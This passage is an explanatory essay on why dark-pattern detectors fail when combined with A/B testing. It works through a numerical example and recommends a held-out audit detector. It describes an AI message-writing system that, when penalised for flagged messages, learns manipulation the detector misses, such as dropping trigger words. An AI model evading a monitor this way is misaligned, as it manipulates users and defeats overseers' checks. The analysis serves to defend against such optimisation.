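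These tools miss many kinds of dark pattern. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns*, listed 68 types and found that eight detection tools could together recognise only 31 of them. Four datasets, with 5,561 examples in all, covered 30. Language models have improved greatly since then and can probably recognise more types. But when an operator combines even a much better detector with A/B testing, the winner is chosen from the variants the detector lets through, including any manipulative ones it misses.

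Suppose an operator has 1,000 messages, of which 100 are manipulative, and a detector as accurate as Yada's removes all but four of the manipulative ones, along with 17 honest ones. We measure each message's effect on return visits in standard deviations of ordinary quality, and assume that manipulation adds three. The best of the 883 remaining honest messages will score about 3.2 on average, and the best of the four manipulative ones about 4.0. So one of those four will probably still win, even though the detector removed 96% of the manipulative messages. The filter still helps, because without it the best manipulative message would have scored about 5.5.

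A system that writes its own messages can make this worse. If it bases the next batch on the winner, that batch will contain more of whatever the detector misses. Penalising the system for flagged messages has a similar effect, because it can avoid the penalty either by not manipulating people or by manipulating them in ways the detector doesn't recognise. Removing the word "only" to evade the detector is much easier than finding an honest message that sells as well.

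One precaution is to audit the system with a second detector, built from different examples, whose results are never used in training or in choosing the winning message. An operator who keeps retraining the system until the second detector finds nothing is optimizing against that detector too.
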